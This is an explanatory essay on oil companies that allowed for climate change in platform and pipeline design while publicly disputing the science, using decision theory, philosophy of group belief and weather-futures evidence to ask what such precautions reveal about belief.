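# Oil companies that designed for climate change while disputing it, and what such preparations show about belief

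## The companies, the 2015 reports and the question they raise

Between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, the oil companies Exxon, Mobil and Shell, along with Exxon's Canadian affiliate Imperial Oil, allowed for a warmer climate when they designed platforms and pipelines or planned work in the Arctic. In the same years, these companies or groups they helped to fund told the public that climate science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts in emissions. In 2015 reporters compared this engineering with the public statements, and many readers have since taken the engineering as proof of what the companies really believed.

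Mobil is the best-known example. A few weeks before the December 1997 conference in Kyoto, where governments agreed on targets for greenhouse gas emissions, Mobil ran an advertisement in the New York Times and the Washington Post that called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". A year earlier, its engineers had written specifications for the Sable project, a group of gas fields off Nova Scotia. The specifications allowed designers to assume that global warming would raise the water level by 0.5 metres over the project's 25-year life. The Los Angeles Times' *Big oil braced for global warming while it fought regulations*, published on 31 December 2015, opened with these two documents.

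The pair allows an unusually direct comparison because one company wrote both. In most of the other cases, one firm did the engineering, while a parent company, a sister company or a trade group ran the public doubt campaign (the advertising, lobbying and funding that stressed the uncertainty of climate science).

### Who owned whom

Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until the end of 1999. On 30 November, they confirmed that the US Federal Trade Commission had approved the terms of their merger (Exxon and Mobil, 1999). Sable started up on 31 December, according to *Sable Offshore Energy Project*, a history by the area's regulator, the Canada-Nova Scotia Offshore Petroleum Board (CNSOPB). So Mobil designed the facilities and Exxon Mobil ran them until it shut the last fields in December 2018, about six years earlier than planned. By then, units of Exxon held 50.8% of the project, Shell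 31.3%, Imperial 9% and two smaller firms the rest, according to figures that Business Recorder took from Exxon's website.

Exxon and Mobil were separate companies before they merged, and this has already caused one scholarly dispute. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared what the companies' scientists wrote with what the companies told the public in newspaper advertisements, and concluded that the companies had misled people. Exxon Mobil objected that the study conflated the two corporations. The objection had some merit, because the internal memos were Exxon's and the pre-merger advertisements in the study were Mobil's.

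In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes looked at the merged company alone. Of its 16 advertisements from 2000 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, 12 expressed doubt, while most of the research papers by Exxon and Exxon Mobil scientists that took a position acknowledged that it was. They also found that Mobil had paid for climate research at Columbia University in the early 1990s and so had its own access to the science. These findings rule out the idea that only Mobil advertised doubt, or that Mobil was uninformed. Supran and Oreskes also argue that the merged company inherited the legal and moral responsibility of both parent companies. That may well be right, but a merger doesn't transfer beliefs, so an Exxon memo from 1988 is poor evidence of what Mobil's managers thought in 1997.

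Imperial Oil is a Canadian company, incorporated in 1880, with its own shareholders and annual report. Exxon Mobil owned about 70% of it in 2015 and 69.6% according to Imperial's *Form 10-K* for 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic*, Imperial's ice researcher Ken Croasdale led a team that studied the effects of warming on Arctic operations from 1986 to 1992 and reported its findings to Exxon's offices in Houston and New Jersey. This is direct evidence that the parent learned of the affiliate's work, which a majority stake alone would not show.

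Shell had the loosest structure of the three groups. Its European headquarters controlled operations everywhere except the United States, where Shell Oil Co. ran the business. Shell Oil was the Shell company that belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a business group that opposed mandatory emission cuts and stressed scientific uncertainty. *Shell withdraws from Global Climate Coalition* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1998) describes an open split within Shell after Kyoto, when the Shell group backed the emission targets while Shell Oil still belonged to a coalition that rejected them.

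People who cite a Shell structure as evidence of hidden belief usually choose Troll A, a Norwegian gas platform whose deck Shell raised by a metre or two, anticipating higher seas. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World What Goes Where in Troll Development* names the Norwegian company, Norske Shell, as the operator that developed it. The contrast between the platform and the coalition is therefore between two Shell companies on different continents, which by 1997 publicly disagreed about climate policy.

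The table sets out the main pairings. Apart from the name of the Troll operator, it follows the Los Angeles Times articles.

| Engineering or planning | Firm behind it | Public doubt set against it | Firm behind that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic studies, 1986–1992 | Imperial Oil | Reply to a shareholder, 1990 | Exxon |
| Troll A deck height, 1989 | Norske Shell | Coalition membership, until 1998 | Shell Oil (US) |
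| Europipe gas pipeline, 1994 | Statoil, Shell, Exxon and others | Coalition mission statement, 1995 | The coalition's members jointly |
| Sable specifications, 1996 | Mobil | Newspaper advertisement, 1997 | Mobil |
| Mackenzie Delta gas plans, early 2000s | Imperial Oil | Grants to groups that questioned the science | Exxon Mobil |

### Events from 1988 to 2002

Most of the dates below come from the same articles, including the second in the series, *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research* (Los Angeles Times).

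- 1988: James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a congressional hearing "with 99% confidence" that global warming was occurring. The United Nations formed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In August an Exxon public affairs manager drafted a memo that advised the company to "Emphasize the uncertainty".
- 1989: Shell announced the change to Troll. Duane LeVine, Exxon's manager of science and strategy development, briefed the board on climate science and on the threat of regulation. The Global Climate Coalition formed in the autumn, by the dating of the Columbia Journalism Review.
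- 1990: Exxon's board opposed a shareholder's proposal for a plan to cut carbon dioxide emissions, on the ground that the facts were "very unclear".
- 1996: Mobil's engineers wrote the Sable specifications.
- 1997: Mobil's advertisement appeared, and in December governments concluded the Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified it.
- 1998: Shell Oil left the coalition in April, as Shell's *Profits and Principles* (1998) records. Ford, Texaco and General Motors were among the companies that followed.
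- 1999: Exxon and Mobil merged, and Sable began production.
- 2002: The coalition disbanded. William O'Keefe, its former chairman, later explained that members were "taking a lot of heat" for a job they had already done.

The sources disagree about when Exxon joined the coalition. The Columbia Journalism Review calls it a founding member, while the Los Angeles Times says it joined in 1992. If Exxon was a founding member, it helped start the coalition in the same year that its board heard LeVine's briefing. Joining in 1992 would leave about three years after the briefing in which the company's view could have shifted.

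### The investigation

The reporting came from the Energy and Environmental Reporting Project at Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism, working with the Los Angeles Times. David Folkenflik reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Steve Coll, the school's dean and the author of a book about Exxon Mobil, had received a tip to look at the company's research into how climate change would affect its business. Coll passed the tip on. Columbia Magazine's *What Exxon Knew* describes the reporters as graduates of the school on a fellowship, working with Susanne Rust, an adjunct professor there, though some accounts call them students.

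Over about a year, the team read hundreds of documents in the Imperial Oil collection at the Glenbow Museum in Calgary and the Exxon Mobil Historical Collection at the University of Texas at Austin. They also read scientific journals and interviewed dozens of people, including former Exxon Mobil employees. The first two articles, published on 9 and 23 October 2015, covered Exxon and Imperial. The third, published on 31 December, added Mobil, Shell and the coalition, and contains most of the engineering evidence.

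Both archives hold the papers of the Exxon side. For Shell, the third article relies on a public announcement, the recollections of former engineers, and a document that the Europipe engineers submitted to European authorities. Shell announced the Troll change and gave rising seas as the reason, and Croasdale described his work at engineering conferences in 1991 and 1992. These disclosures are hard to reconcile with the article's statement that the companies were "quietly" protecting their projects. The companies had not hidden the work, although few newspaper readers would have come across it.

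Six outside organisations helped pay for the project: the Energy Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the Rockefeller Family Fund, the Lorana Sullivan Foundation and the Tellus Mater Foundation. The first two articles did not originally name them. The Columbia Journalism Review found that the project's website did not list the funders until 6 November, and that the newspaper added them to the articles after Exxon Mobil's complaint became public. It also noted that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund had taken a strong stance against fossil fuels. The Rockefeller Family Fund wrote in The New York Review of Books that it had hoped a better understanding of the history would build support for strong climate policy.

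Exxon Mobil had complained to Columbia's president in a letter dated 20 November. The company alleged, among other things, that the reporters had given it only one day to answer questions on one story, had colluded with Inside Climate News, a non-profit outlet that published similar findings in September, and had misread LeVine's 1989 briefing as a plan to mislead the public. Coll replied point by point. *Columbia Dean Issues Forceful Defense Against Exxon's Misconduct Allegations* (2015) summarises his answer, though its publisher, Inside Climate News, was not neutral, as it was one of the two outlets under attack. Emails showed that Rust had sent specific questions a month before publication. Coll called the collusion charge an invention and wrote that the company really objected to the emphasis of the articles, since it had not challenged their facts.

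The funders' motives are a reason to check the choice of subject and the framing, but a weaker reason to doubt the documents, which are in archives that other researchers can visit. Exxon Mobil wrote its letter almost six weeks before the third article appeared, so neither the complaint nor Coll's reply settles anything about Sable or Troll.

### Three claims that people run together

"Exxon knew" became shorthand for the whole affair. The phrase covers at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the companies knew of the risk, that they believed the forecasts of warming, and that they publicly said things they believed were false.

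Knowledge of the risk is the easiest to establish, because it requires only that people inside a firm had told those in charge what the science indicated. Exxon's directors knew of the risk by 1989, when LeVine told them that scientists generally agreed that gases from fossil fuels could raise global temperatures by 2.7 to 8.1 degrees Fahrenheit (1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius) by the middle of the next century, "with generally negative consequences".

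Believing a forecast takes more than receiving it. A director can hear a forecast, understand it and still think it has an even chance of being wrong. LeVine's own range ran from modest warming to three times as much. O'Keefe said in 2015 that nobody in the coalition had denied the existence of global warming and that the doubt was about how well models could project its effects. He had an obvious interest in remembering it that way. Still, the position he describes is coherent, and a memo showing that a company had received the forecasts does not refute it.

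A charge of insincerity requires a particular statement, a speaker, and evidence of what that speaker thought at the time. Mobil's 1997 advertisement is harder to call insincere than it first appears. In it, Mobil stated that scientists could not predict "with certainty" whether temperatures would rise, by how much and where, and a person who thought warming very likely could have signed that sentence. Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, went further in 1999, telling shareholders that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or on "sheer speculation". Imperial's team had used models of this sort, from NASA and the Canadian Climate Centre, to plan for the Arctic. That makes Raymond's remark look bad, but the team were an affiliate's engineers working in 1992, and Raymond was the parent company's chief executive speaking seven years later.

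An executive can be insincere without fully believing the forecasts. One who thinks there is a one in three chance of serious warming, but announces that it will not happen, is claiming confidence they do not have. A company can also mislead the public without lying, by making true statements about uncertainty while leaving out what its own scientists regard as settled. This is close to what Supran and Oreskes allege.

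The engineering is mainly relevant to the question of belief. It may show a revealed belief, which an observer attributes to a person or firm based on what it does rather than what it says. The companies' conduct here was usually to include a design allowance, an extra margin, such as added deck height, that engineers build into a structure for a possible future condition. Such an allowance is a hedge, meaning spending now to reduce the loss if a feared event happens. Exxon Mobil relied on this point in its defence when its spokesman Alan Jeffers told the Los Angeles Times that big projects take account of many risks, "likely and unlikely".

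Croasdale's advice to Imperial shows why the distinction matters. His team calculated that warming could lengthen the ice-free drilling season in the Beaufort Sea from two months to between three and five, and he estimated that this might cut the costs of exploratory drilling and construction by 30% to 50%. According to the Los Angeles Times, he did not recommend investing based on those scenarios because he thought the science was still uncertain. He did advise the company to allow for higher seas, bigger waves and thawing permafrost, the permanently frozen ground on which northern buildings and pipelines rest. So he thought the forecasts justified protection but not investment in the expectation of lower costs, which is roughly what one would expect from someone who gave them a moderate probability.

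## When protecting against a risk shows belief in it

Inferring a moderate probability from Croasdale's advice follows a method that decision theorists have used for almost a century. Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proposed in works published in 1931 and 1937 that an observer can measure how strongly people believe something from the bets they would accept. Someone who will pay at most $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains tomorrow gives rain a probability of about 30%. De Finetti wrote that the terms on which people are prepared to bet on an event show how probable they think it is, a line that *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) treats as the promise of the whole approach. The method appeals to anyone studying a company because a taller platform costs the firm money, while an advertisement commits it to very little.

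The American statistician Leonard Savage stated the idea in its general form in 1954. He proved that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can describe that person as having a probability for each way the world might be and a utility (a number for how much they value it) for each outcome. In this description, the person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Savage's proof yields exactly one set of probabilities per person only on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same to the person however the world turns out.

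Suppose an oil firm is indifferent between a promise of $1 million if the sea rises by half a metre and a promise of $1 million if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to the firm either way, it gives the rise a probability of one half. But if the sea did rise, the firm would have platforms to repair and might be short of cash, so each dollar might be worth twice as much to it. Its indifference would then imply a probability of one third, because one third times two equals two thirds times one. The choice alone doesn't show which probability the firm assigns.

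Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Any choices that fit one pair of probabilities and utilities also fit endlessly many other pairs. If a person's choices fit the probabilities p and the utilities u, we can replace p with any other probabilities q, as long as none of them is zero, by multiplying the utility in each state of the world by p/q. Since q × (p/q) × u equals p × u, every option keeps the same expected utility and the person would make the same choices.

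### Bets that mislead

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) gives an example in which inferring belief from bets would be a serious mistake. A foreigner tries to learn who will win an election by watching how a local expert bets. The expert is sure that one candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no winnings could matter to her afterwards. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and the foreigner concludes that she expects him to lose.

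In another case, which the game theorist Robert Aumann sketched in correspondence with Savage, a Mr Smith bets on whether his wife will survive an operation. In one of Baccelli's versions, he thinks her chances are even but would become far more cautious about money if she died. If the prize is $100, he would rather bet on an event he considers only 10% likely, in which she lives, than on her death. If the prize is $9, he would rather bet on her death. An observer who sees this reversal can at least tell that something is wrong. When the value of money differs between states by a constant factor, as in the oil firm's case, the choices are consistent and the observer sees no such sign. An observer of a company often has only one choice to go on anyway, such as the height of one platform.

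Theorists have proposed two remedies. Baccelli argued in 2015 that identifying beliefs requires evidence beyond actual choices, such as what people say they would prefer in hypothetical situations. The economist Jacques Drèze looked instead at people who can influence the event, since the effort they put into changing its probability gives more information about their beliefs. In the 2019 paper, Baccelli disputes that such influence is strictly necessary, but he doesn't claim to have fixed the method. No single oil company could noticeably alter the sea level within the life of a platform, although AI companies can alter the odds of some of the harms they prepare for. To estimate the probability an oil company assigned to a risk, and not just a rough range, an observer therefore needs evidence of what its people said as well as what it built, preferably what employees wrote to one another.

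### The rule for one precaution

A precaution is a bet at a fixed price. Let C be its cost, p the probability of the feared event and D the loss that the precaution would avoid. Without protection the firm expects to lose p × D on average. With protection it pays C whatever happens. A firm that cares only about average cost will therefore protect if

C < p × D, or equivalently p > C/D.

The ratio C/D is the threshold probability, the lowest probability at which the protection is worth buying. Weather forecasters have long used this rule to advise people such as road crews, who must decide whether to treat a road before they know if it will freeze. *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to work by Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which precautions cost a tenth of the loss, so it is worth acting whenever the forecast probability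 is above 10%.

Suppose higher seas would do $300 million of damage to a platform, and a $15 million addition to the deck would prevent all of it. The addition is worth building if the firm thinks the chance of higher seas is above 15/300, or 5%. If the only effective protection were a different structure costing an extra $200 million, the threshold would be 200/300, or about 67%.

| Probability the firm gives to higher seas | Expected loss without protection | Would it pay $15 million? | Would it pay $200 million? |
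|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 million | No | No |
| 10% | $30 million | Yes | No |
| 60% | $180 million | Yes | No |
| 90% | $270 million | Yes | Yes |

A firm that puts the chance of higher seas at 10% and a firm that puts it at 90% both buy the cheap addition, so the purchase shows only that a firm's probability is above 5%. If a firm buys the expensive structure, an observer can conclude that its probability is above 60%.

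Precautions often come in steps, and an observer can also infer something about a firm's beliefs from where it stops. Suppose a first extra metre of deck height costs $15 million and would avoid $300 million of damage in a given event, while a second would cost $40 million and avoid only a further $50 million. The first metre is worth buying if the firm thinks the event is more than 5% likely, and the second if it thinks the event is more than 80% likely. A firm that buys only the first therefore puts the probability between 5% and 80%. That range is wide, but it has an upper limit, which an observer could not infer from the purchase of the first metre alone.

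These thresholds depend on how the firm values money. If the $300 million loss would bankrupt it, the firm might reasonably treat the loss as $600 million, which would halve the thresholds to 2.5% and 33%. *Meteorology 5540*, a set of University of Utah course notes, warns forecasters of the same difficulty, since a catastrophe may be too unlikely to reach the threshold and yet would ruin the client if it happened. So a very cautious firm can buy expensive protection against something it considers unlikely. This is state-dependent utility again, as an engineer would meet it.

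Delay, by contrast, raises the threshold. If the damage would come only at the end of a platform's 25-year life, and the firm discounts future money at 7% a year, $300 million of damage counts as about $55 million today. The threshold for the cheap addition rises from 5% to 27%, and the $200 million structure would be a bad purchase even if the damage were certain. A cheap precaution against a distant loss can thus show a stronger belief than its price suggests. An outsider who knows only how high a deck stands can't work out a threshold without some idea of the cost, the size of the avoidable loss and its date.

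### How far one purchase should move an observer

The rule assumes that firms calculate exactly, but engineers misjudge costs, managers overrule them, and some firms add safety margins out of habit. An observer can allow for this by using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the conduct if the firm holds the belief, divided by its probability if the firm doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds (the odds that the firm holds the belief, before seeing the conduct) by this ratio gives the updated odds.

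Suppose every firm is either convinced, putting the probability of the risk at 90%, or doubtful, putting it at 10%. Suppose also that 95% of convinced firms and 85% of doubtful firms would buy the $15 million addition. The likelihood ratio is then 95/85, or about 1.12. An observer who initially saw a one in three chance that a firm was convinced (odds of 1 to 2) would, after learning of the purchase, raise that chance by about three percentage points, to 36% (odds of 0.56 to 1).

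If 60% of convinced firms and 5% of doubtful ones would buy the $200 million structure, convinced firms are 12 times as likely to buy it. A purchase would then turn the same starting odds of 1 to 2 into 6 to 1, an 86% probability that the firm is convinced.

Even several cheap precautions together provide limited evidence of belief. Five with a likelihood ratio of 1.12 each would raise the observer's estimate from 33% to about 47%, and only if the five decisions were independent. Engineers who work for one employer or follow one design manual don't make independent decisions, so a long list of modest allowances may be little more informative than a single one.

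The result also depends on which beliefs the observer is comparing. If 85% of doubtful firms, which put the risk at 10%, would buy the cheap addition, but only 10% of dismissive firms, which put it at 1%, would do so, the ratio is 8.5, which is substantial. A cheap allowance is therefore decent evidence that a firm did not dismiss the risk, but poor evidence that it was convinced. When an executive calls the forecasts "sheer speculation", as in the statement quoted earlier, a design allowance by the same people gives some reason to doubt that they believed it. When a company says that the science is too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts, the allowance is to be expected whether the company put the risk at 10% or 90%.

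### When a firm does nothing

Under the rule, a firm that turns down the $15 million addition puts the probability of higher seas below 5%. Refusing something cheap can be more informative than buying it. With the figures above, 5% of convinced firms and 15% of doubtful ones would refuse, so the observer's probability that the firm is convinced falls from 33% to 14%, a bigger change than the purchase produced. Refusing the $200 million structure shows much less, because a firm that puts the probability at 60% thinks higher seas are more likely than not but still has good reason not to buy it.

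Inaction has other explanations, too. The field may run dry before the sea rises much, so D would be close to zero for that project even if everyone firmly believed in warming. An insurer or a government may bear the loss. The firm may plan to strengthen the platform later, once it knows more, which is often sensible if waiting adds little to the cost. Its managers may expect to retire before any damage occurs, or nobody may have asked whether the platform needed protection. Critics sometimes cite a company's failure to prepare as evidence that it didn't take climate change seriously, and its preparations as evidence that it secretly did. Each inference can be right in a particular case, but someone who makes both needs to say what the costs were, because otherwise anything the company did would count against it.

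### Accepting a figure without believing it

The calculations so far assume that a firm acts on its probabilities, but engineers often act on a single assumed figure. A deck can have only one height, so a design team has to choose one figure for future sea level rise, even if its members think the rise could be anywhere between zero and a metre. They then treat that figure as given in every later calculation.

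Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as an involuntary disposition that comes in degrees. Acceptance, for Cohen, is a voluntary, all-or-nothing decision to take a proposition as a premise, along with whatever follows from it. A defence lawyer, for example, can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial while privately doubting it. Alston borrowed Cohen's distinction in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* to describe religious commitment.

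In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) added that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, even though it is relevant in both. An engineer might accept a half-metre rise in sea level when setting the height of a deck, because an underestimate could be disastrous, but not when a colleague offers an even-money bet on the tide gauge. Her choices are consistent because the consequences of error differ between the two decisions, which makes different premises sensible.

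The Sable specifications fit this account well, since they let designers "assume" the rise. A reader who takes a design figure as the company's forecast mistakes acceptance for belief.

Design figures still carry some information about belief. Bratman also denied that acceptance is mere supposition or pretence, and a team that spends money on an assumption, for example by adding half a metre of steel, has usually judged it to be at least a realistic possibility. Because the team may accept the assumption without believing it, the figure is a less reliable guide to how probable they thought the event was, but it does suggest that they didn't dismiss the risk.

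The distinction between accepting a proposition and believing it can also help the companies' critics. A board that tells the public the science is unsettled may accept that claim because it suits the company's commercial interests, while its members privately believe something else. Whether the company is then lying depends on what it means for a company to believe something.

### Whose belief it is

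A firm's engineers and directors may disagree, and even agreement among individuals doesn't guarantee a coherent group view. Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied this problem as the discursive dilemma. In an invented example, a committee of three will raise a platform's deck only if the sea will rise and the rise would damage the platform. Anna thinks both are true. Ben expects the rise but thinks the platform would survive it. Clara thinks a rise would damage the platform but doesn't expect one. A majority expects a rise and a majority thinks a rise would do damage, but only Anna thinks the deck needs raising. The committee therefore raises the deck if it votes on each premise, but not if it votes on the conclusion. An outsider who saw the raised deck would infer that the firm thought it needed raising, although two of the three people responsible thought it didn't.

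Many philosophers have favoured the view that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to treat as the group's view. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects that this joint-acceptance account can't separate a group's beliefs from its lies. Oxford University Press' *Group belief* sets out the objection with a slightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe that smoking causes cancer, but because of the money at stake they jointly decide that the company's official position will be that it doesn't. The joint-acceptance account wrongly implies that the company now believes smoking is safe and that its advertisements are sincere.

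Lackey's alternative ties group belief more closely to individuals. A group believes something if a significant share of its operative members (those with authority over the matter) believe it and their combined grounds are not substantively incoherent. A group lies if it states something it believes to be false, intending to deceive. *When do groups know?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, argues that if the oil company BP lied when it called the chemicals used on an oil spill safe, it must have believed they were unsafe.

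*Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) describes a very similar case. Scientists at F, a fictional fossil fuel firm, confirm the science of climate change in an internal report to the board. The directors sincerely reject the report for ideological reasons. F then places a newspaper advertisement saying that climate science is poorly understood and that there is no proof fossil fuels have affected global temperatures. The question is whether F lied, given that the people who approved the text believed it.

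Hormio answers that it did. F assigned its scientists to assess the science, so they are the operative members on that question, and their conclusion is F's belief. The directors are operative only on what F should do about it. Hormio adds two conditions for an honest group statement. The statement must not conflict with what the group knows through its experts, unless the group can give a coherent reason, and the group must have formed its position in good faith on the best available evidence. F meets neither condition, and hiring a consultancy with more congenial views wouldn't change that.

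This is persuasive as a standard for what a company may responsibly publish, but it has a drawback as a finding about belief: F can lie even if no one at F said anything they thought false. Most people who hear that a company lied will assume that someone did. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a reply to Lackey, argues that no single account of group belief fits every case. If so, anyone who writes that Exxon or Mobil "believed" in warming should say whether they mean the scientists, the directors or the firm's official position.

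Hormio's argument also supports the case from engineering less than it may appear to, because it depends on experts whom the company has asked to judge the science, and on their findings reaching the people in charge. A structural engineer who allows for a higher sea has authority over the deck but not over whether climate models are reliable, and the directors may never see the specification. Exxon's 1989 board briefing is far better evidence than any platform that the findings reached those in charge. The wording of the company's statement also matters, since Hormio grants that the verdict would differ if F had called the science reliable and argued against immediate action on economic grounds. Mobil's 1997 advertisement, which stressed uncertainty without denying the risk, falls between that position and F's flat statement.

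### Climate beliefs in market prices

Some researchers have inferred beliefs about warming from financial markets, with much more success than a single oil platform allows. In *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate*, Schlenker and Taylor (2019) used weather futures, contracts on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange whose value depends on the temperature at a given airport over a given month. The revised version of the paper covers eight US cities from 2001 to 2020.

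The summer contracts count cooling degree days. A day with an average temperature of 85°F counts as 20, because it is 20 degrees above the 65°F at which buildings need neither heating nor cooling. Each degree day is worth $20, so a trader who buys a July contract at 300 degree days makes $600 if the month ends at 330. Winter contracts count heating degree days, which measure how far the average temperature falls below 65°F.

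Schlenker and Taylor had to separate traders' beliefs about the climate from ordinary weather forecasts. They showed that prices respond to coming weather only about two weeks ahead, which fits how quickly forecasts lose accuracy. They therefore used the average price in the fourth week before each contract month began, when traders could know little beyond what was normal for the place and season. If that price drifted over the years, the traders' idea of normal had changed.

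The price of a summer contract rose by about 2.4 degree days a year for each month from June to September, or roughly 50 over the whole period, which is worth $1,000 per contract. Weather stations recorded a rise of about 3 a year, which was not significantly different statistically from the market's trend. Winter prices fell by about 1 heating degree day a year, while the stations recorded a fall of about 2. Across cities and months, the trends in prices followed the climate models more closely than the stations' records, which suggests that traders relied on the science and didn't simply extend recent experience. The exception was February in the north-east, where prices implied colder weather, in line with newer research on Arctic air that the older models did not include.

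The prices of these contracts are better evidence of belief than a raised deck. The contracts pay out only on temperature, and the researchers had thousands of prices to study rather than a single purchase. Most importantly, traders can take either side, so, as a column on VoxEU pointed out, anyone who doubted the warming trend could have made money by betting against it. An engineer who thinks a design allowance is too generous has no similar way to profit from that view.

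State-dependent utility complicates even this evidence. Many of the traders are insurers and energy companies that want protection, and they may pay more than the contract is worth on average. A constant premium would distort the level of prices but not their trend, so the finding that expectations shifted is fairly safe. However, it covers a much shorter horizon than the decades a platform designer in 1989 had to consider. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* noted that the prices concern weather only weeks away, and that investors might recognise warming as it happens without believing the more severe long-term forecasts.

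Studies of longer-lived assets have given mixed results. According to Schlenker and Taylor, some earlier researchers found that property and municipal bond prices reflected the risk of rising seas and that farmland prices reflected expected changes in climate, while others found that the stock market underreacted to predictable climate trends. Schlenker and Taylor also remark that people may hold different private and public beliefs about climate change, particularly if some views are more expedient than others. The prices they studied can't be used to test this, because the market is anonymous and trades can't be compared with the traders' public statements. Oil companies did make public statements, but there is far less evidence of what they privately believed.

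### Questions to put to a precaution

Anyone who wants to argue from a company's precaution to its beliefs should first try to answer these questions.

- How dear was it, compared with the loss it would avoid? A precaution that cost 5% of the avoidable loss is compatible with almost any belief short of dismissal. One that cost two thirds of it is hard to explain without either a high probability or an unusual fear of ruin. It also helps to know which further precautions the firm considered and turned down.
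- Who required it? If a regulator, an insurer, a lender or a design code demanded the allowance, convinced and doubtful firms would both have complied, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The requirement is then better evidence of what the regulator or insurer thought. If the firm chose the allowance itself, one should ask which people in the firm chose it and whether they had any part in its public statements.
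- Was it secret or open? A firm may announce a precaution to please customers or officials, so a precaution with no audience is usually better evidence of belief. But a firm that announced its reasons has hardly concealed them, which weakens any charge that it hid what it knew. The two effects pull against each other, and critics can't claim the benefit of both for the same project.
- What else explains it? A higher deck also protects against storm waves and a sinking seabed, and an engineer who is already raising it for those reasons can add an allowance for warming at very little extra cost. Only that extra cost counts as C.

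## Design documents for platforms and pipelines

Most of the engineering evidence comes from four projects: Shell's Troll gas platform, the Europipe gas pipeline, Mobil's Sable gas fields and Imperial's plans for the Mackenzie Delta. The designers of Troll and Sable allowed for sea-level rise. What this allowance shows about their beliefs depends on how engineers set deck height.

### How high a deck has to stand

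Waves pass between a platform's legs, but a crest that hits the broad deck above can wreck the whole structure. To set the deck's height, engineers start from average sea level and add the tide, storm surge (water piled up by wind and low air pressure) and extreme wave crest that could coincide in a very bad storm. They then add a clearance, called the air gap, and an allowance for any sinking they expect in the seabed. In an invented example with 2 metres for tide and surge, 18 for the crest and 1.5 for the air gap, the underside of the deck would stand 21.5 metres above average sea level. Allowing half a metre for sea-level rise would raise it to 22 metres.

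Designers define the extreme wave by its probability. A hundred-year wave is one with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year. Over 25 years, a platform has a 22% chance of being hit by at least one higher wave, so designers also consider much rarer events. The Canadian standard described in the Joint Public Review Panel's (1997) report on Sable lets them leave a hazard out of the design only if its annual probability is below one in 10,000.

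A small rise in sea level matters because it makes waves more likely to reach a platform's deck. Suppose the one-in-100-year wave crest is 18 metres high and the one-in-10,000-year crest is 23 metres, so a crest ten times rarer is 2.5 metres higher. If the sea rises by half a metre, a strike on the deck becomes about 1.6 times as likely (10 to the power of 0.5/2.5). An annual chance of one in 10,000 becomes about one in 6,300, and the chance over 25 years rises from 0.25% to 0.40%. For a platform worth $1 billion, this adds about $1.5 million to the expected loss, not counting the lives of the crew.

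This complicates the threshold rule, which compares a precaution's cost with the loss it avoids. On these figures, a firm that cared only about money would refuse to pay $5 million for the extra half-metre even if it were certain that the sea would rise. Engineers would probably add it anyway to meet a standard. Once they assume a higher sea, they raise the deck until the chance of a strike is back within the standard. Nobody needs to estimate how likely the higher sea is, which is one reason a deck's height is a poor measure of belief.

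Companies also raise decks for reasons unrelated to climate, as Phillips did at the Ekofisk oil field, which it operated in the Norwegian North Sea. As Phillips extracted the oil, the porous chalk that had held it collapsed and the seabed sank. Late in 1984 the company learned that the water was three metres deeper than before, and by 1986 the subsidence had reached 3.6 metres, according to *European Coasts*, a survey of coastal engineering. That is seven times the Sable allowance. Lars Takla, a manager at Phillips, recalled in an interview for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Jacking provides the solution* that a few more metres of subsidence would have brought the field to the critical wave height in the platforms' design criteria.

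Engineers considered at least 30 remedies. They first dismissed lifting the platforms as a "Donald Duck" solution, but they did it in the summer of 1987. They cut through the steel legs, jacked up the decks by six metres or more and bolted in new sections. The job required about 120 purpose-built jacks and a halt in production. They couldn't lift the field's huge storage tank, so they built a breakwater around it two years later.

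Ekofisk also showed that raising a finished platform is much harder than designing a taller one. Troll's designers were working in Norwegian waters only two years after the Ekofisk platforms were jacked up. An extra metre in the design was a hedge against anything that might reduce the air gap, including errors in their own estimates of waves and subsidence.

### Troll, 1989

In 1989 Shell proposed raising its planned Troll platform, a $3 billion project, by a metre or two because of rising seas. The original plan put it 30 metres above the water. The Los Angeles Times mentions no regulator, insurer or design code that required the change, so Shell seems to have chosen the extra height freely. That makes Troll the best of the four cases for inferring belief. It was also the least secret, because Shell announced both the change and the reason.

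Other accounts add little support. Feit and Muffett (2018), in *A Crack in the Shell*, a report for the Center for International Environmental Law, repeat the story, but their source is the Los Angeles Times. They connect it with a confidential study that Jacobs, Griffiths and colleagues (1988) had completed for Shell in 1986, which mentioned that rising seas could affect offshore platforms, to an uncertain degree. The timing suggests that the study may have influenced the platform's design, but Feit and Muffett cite no document showing that the designers had read it, and they acknowledge that the study found no immediate need to relocate facilities.

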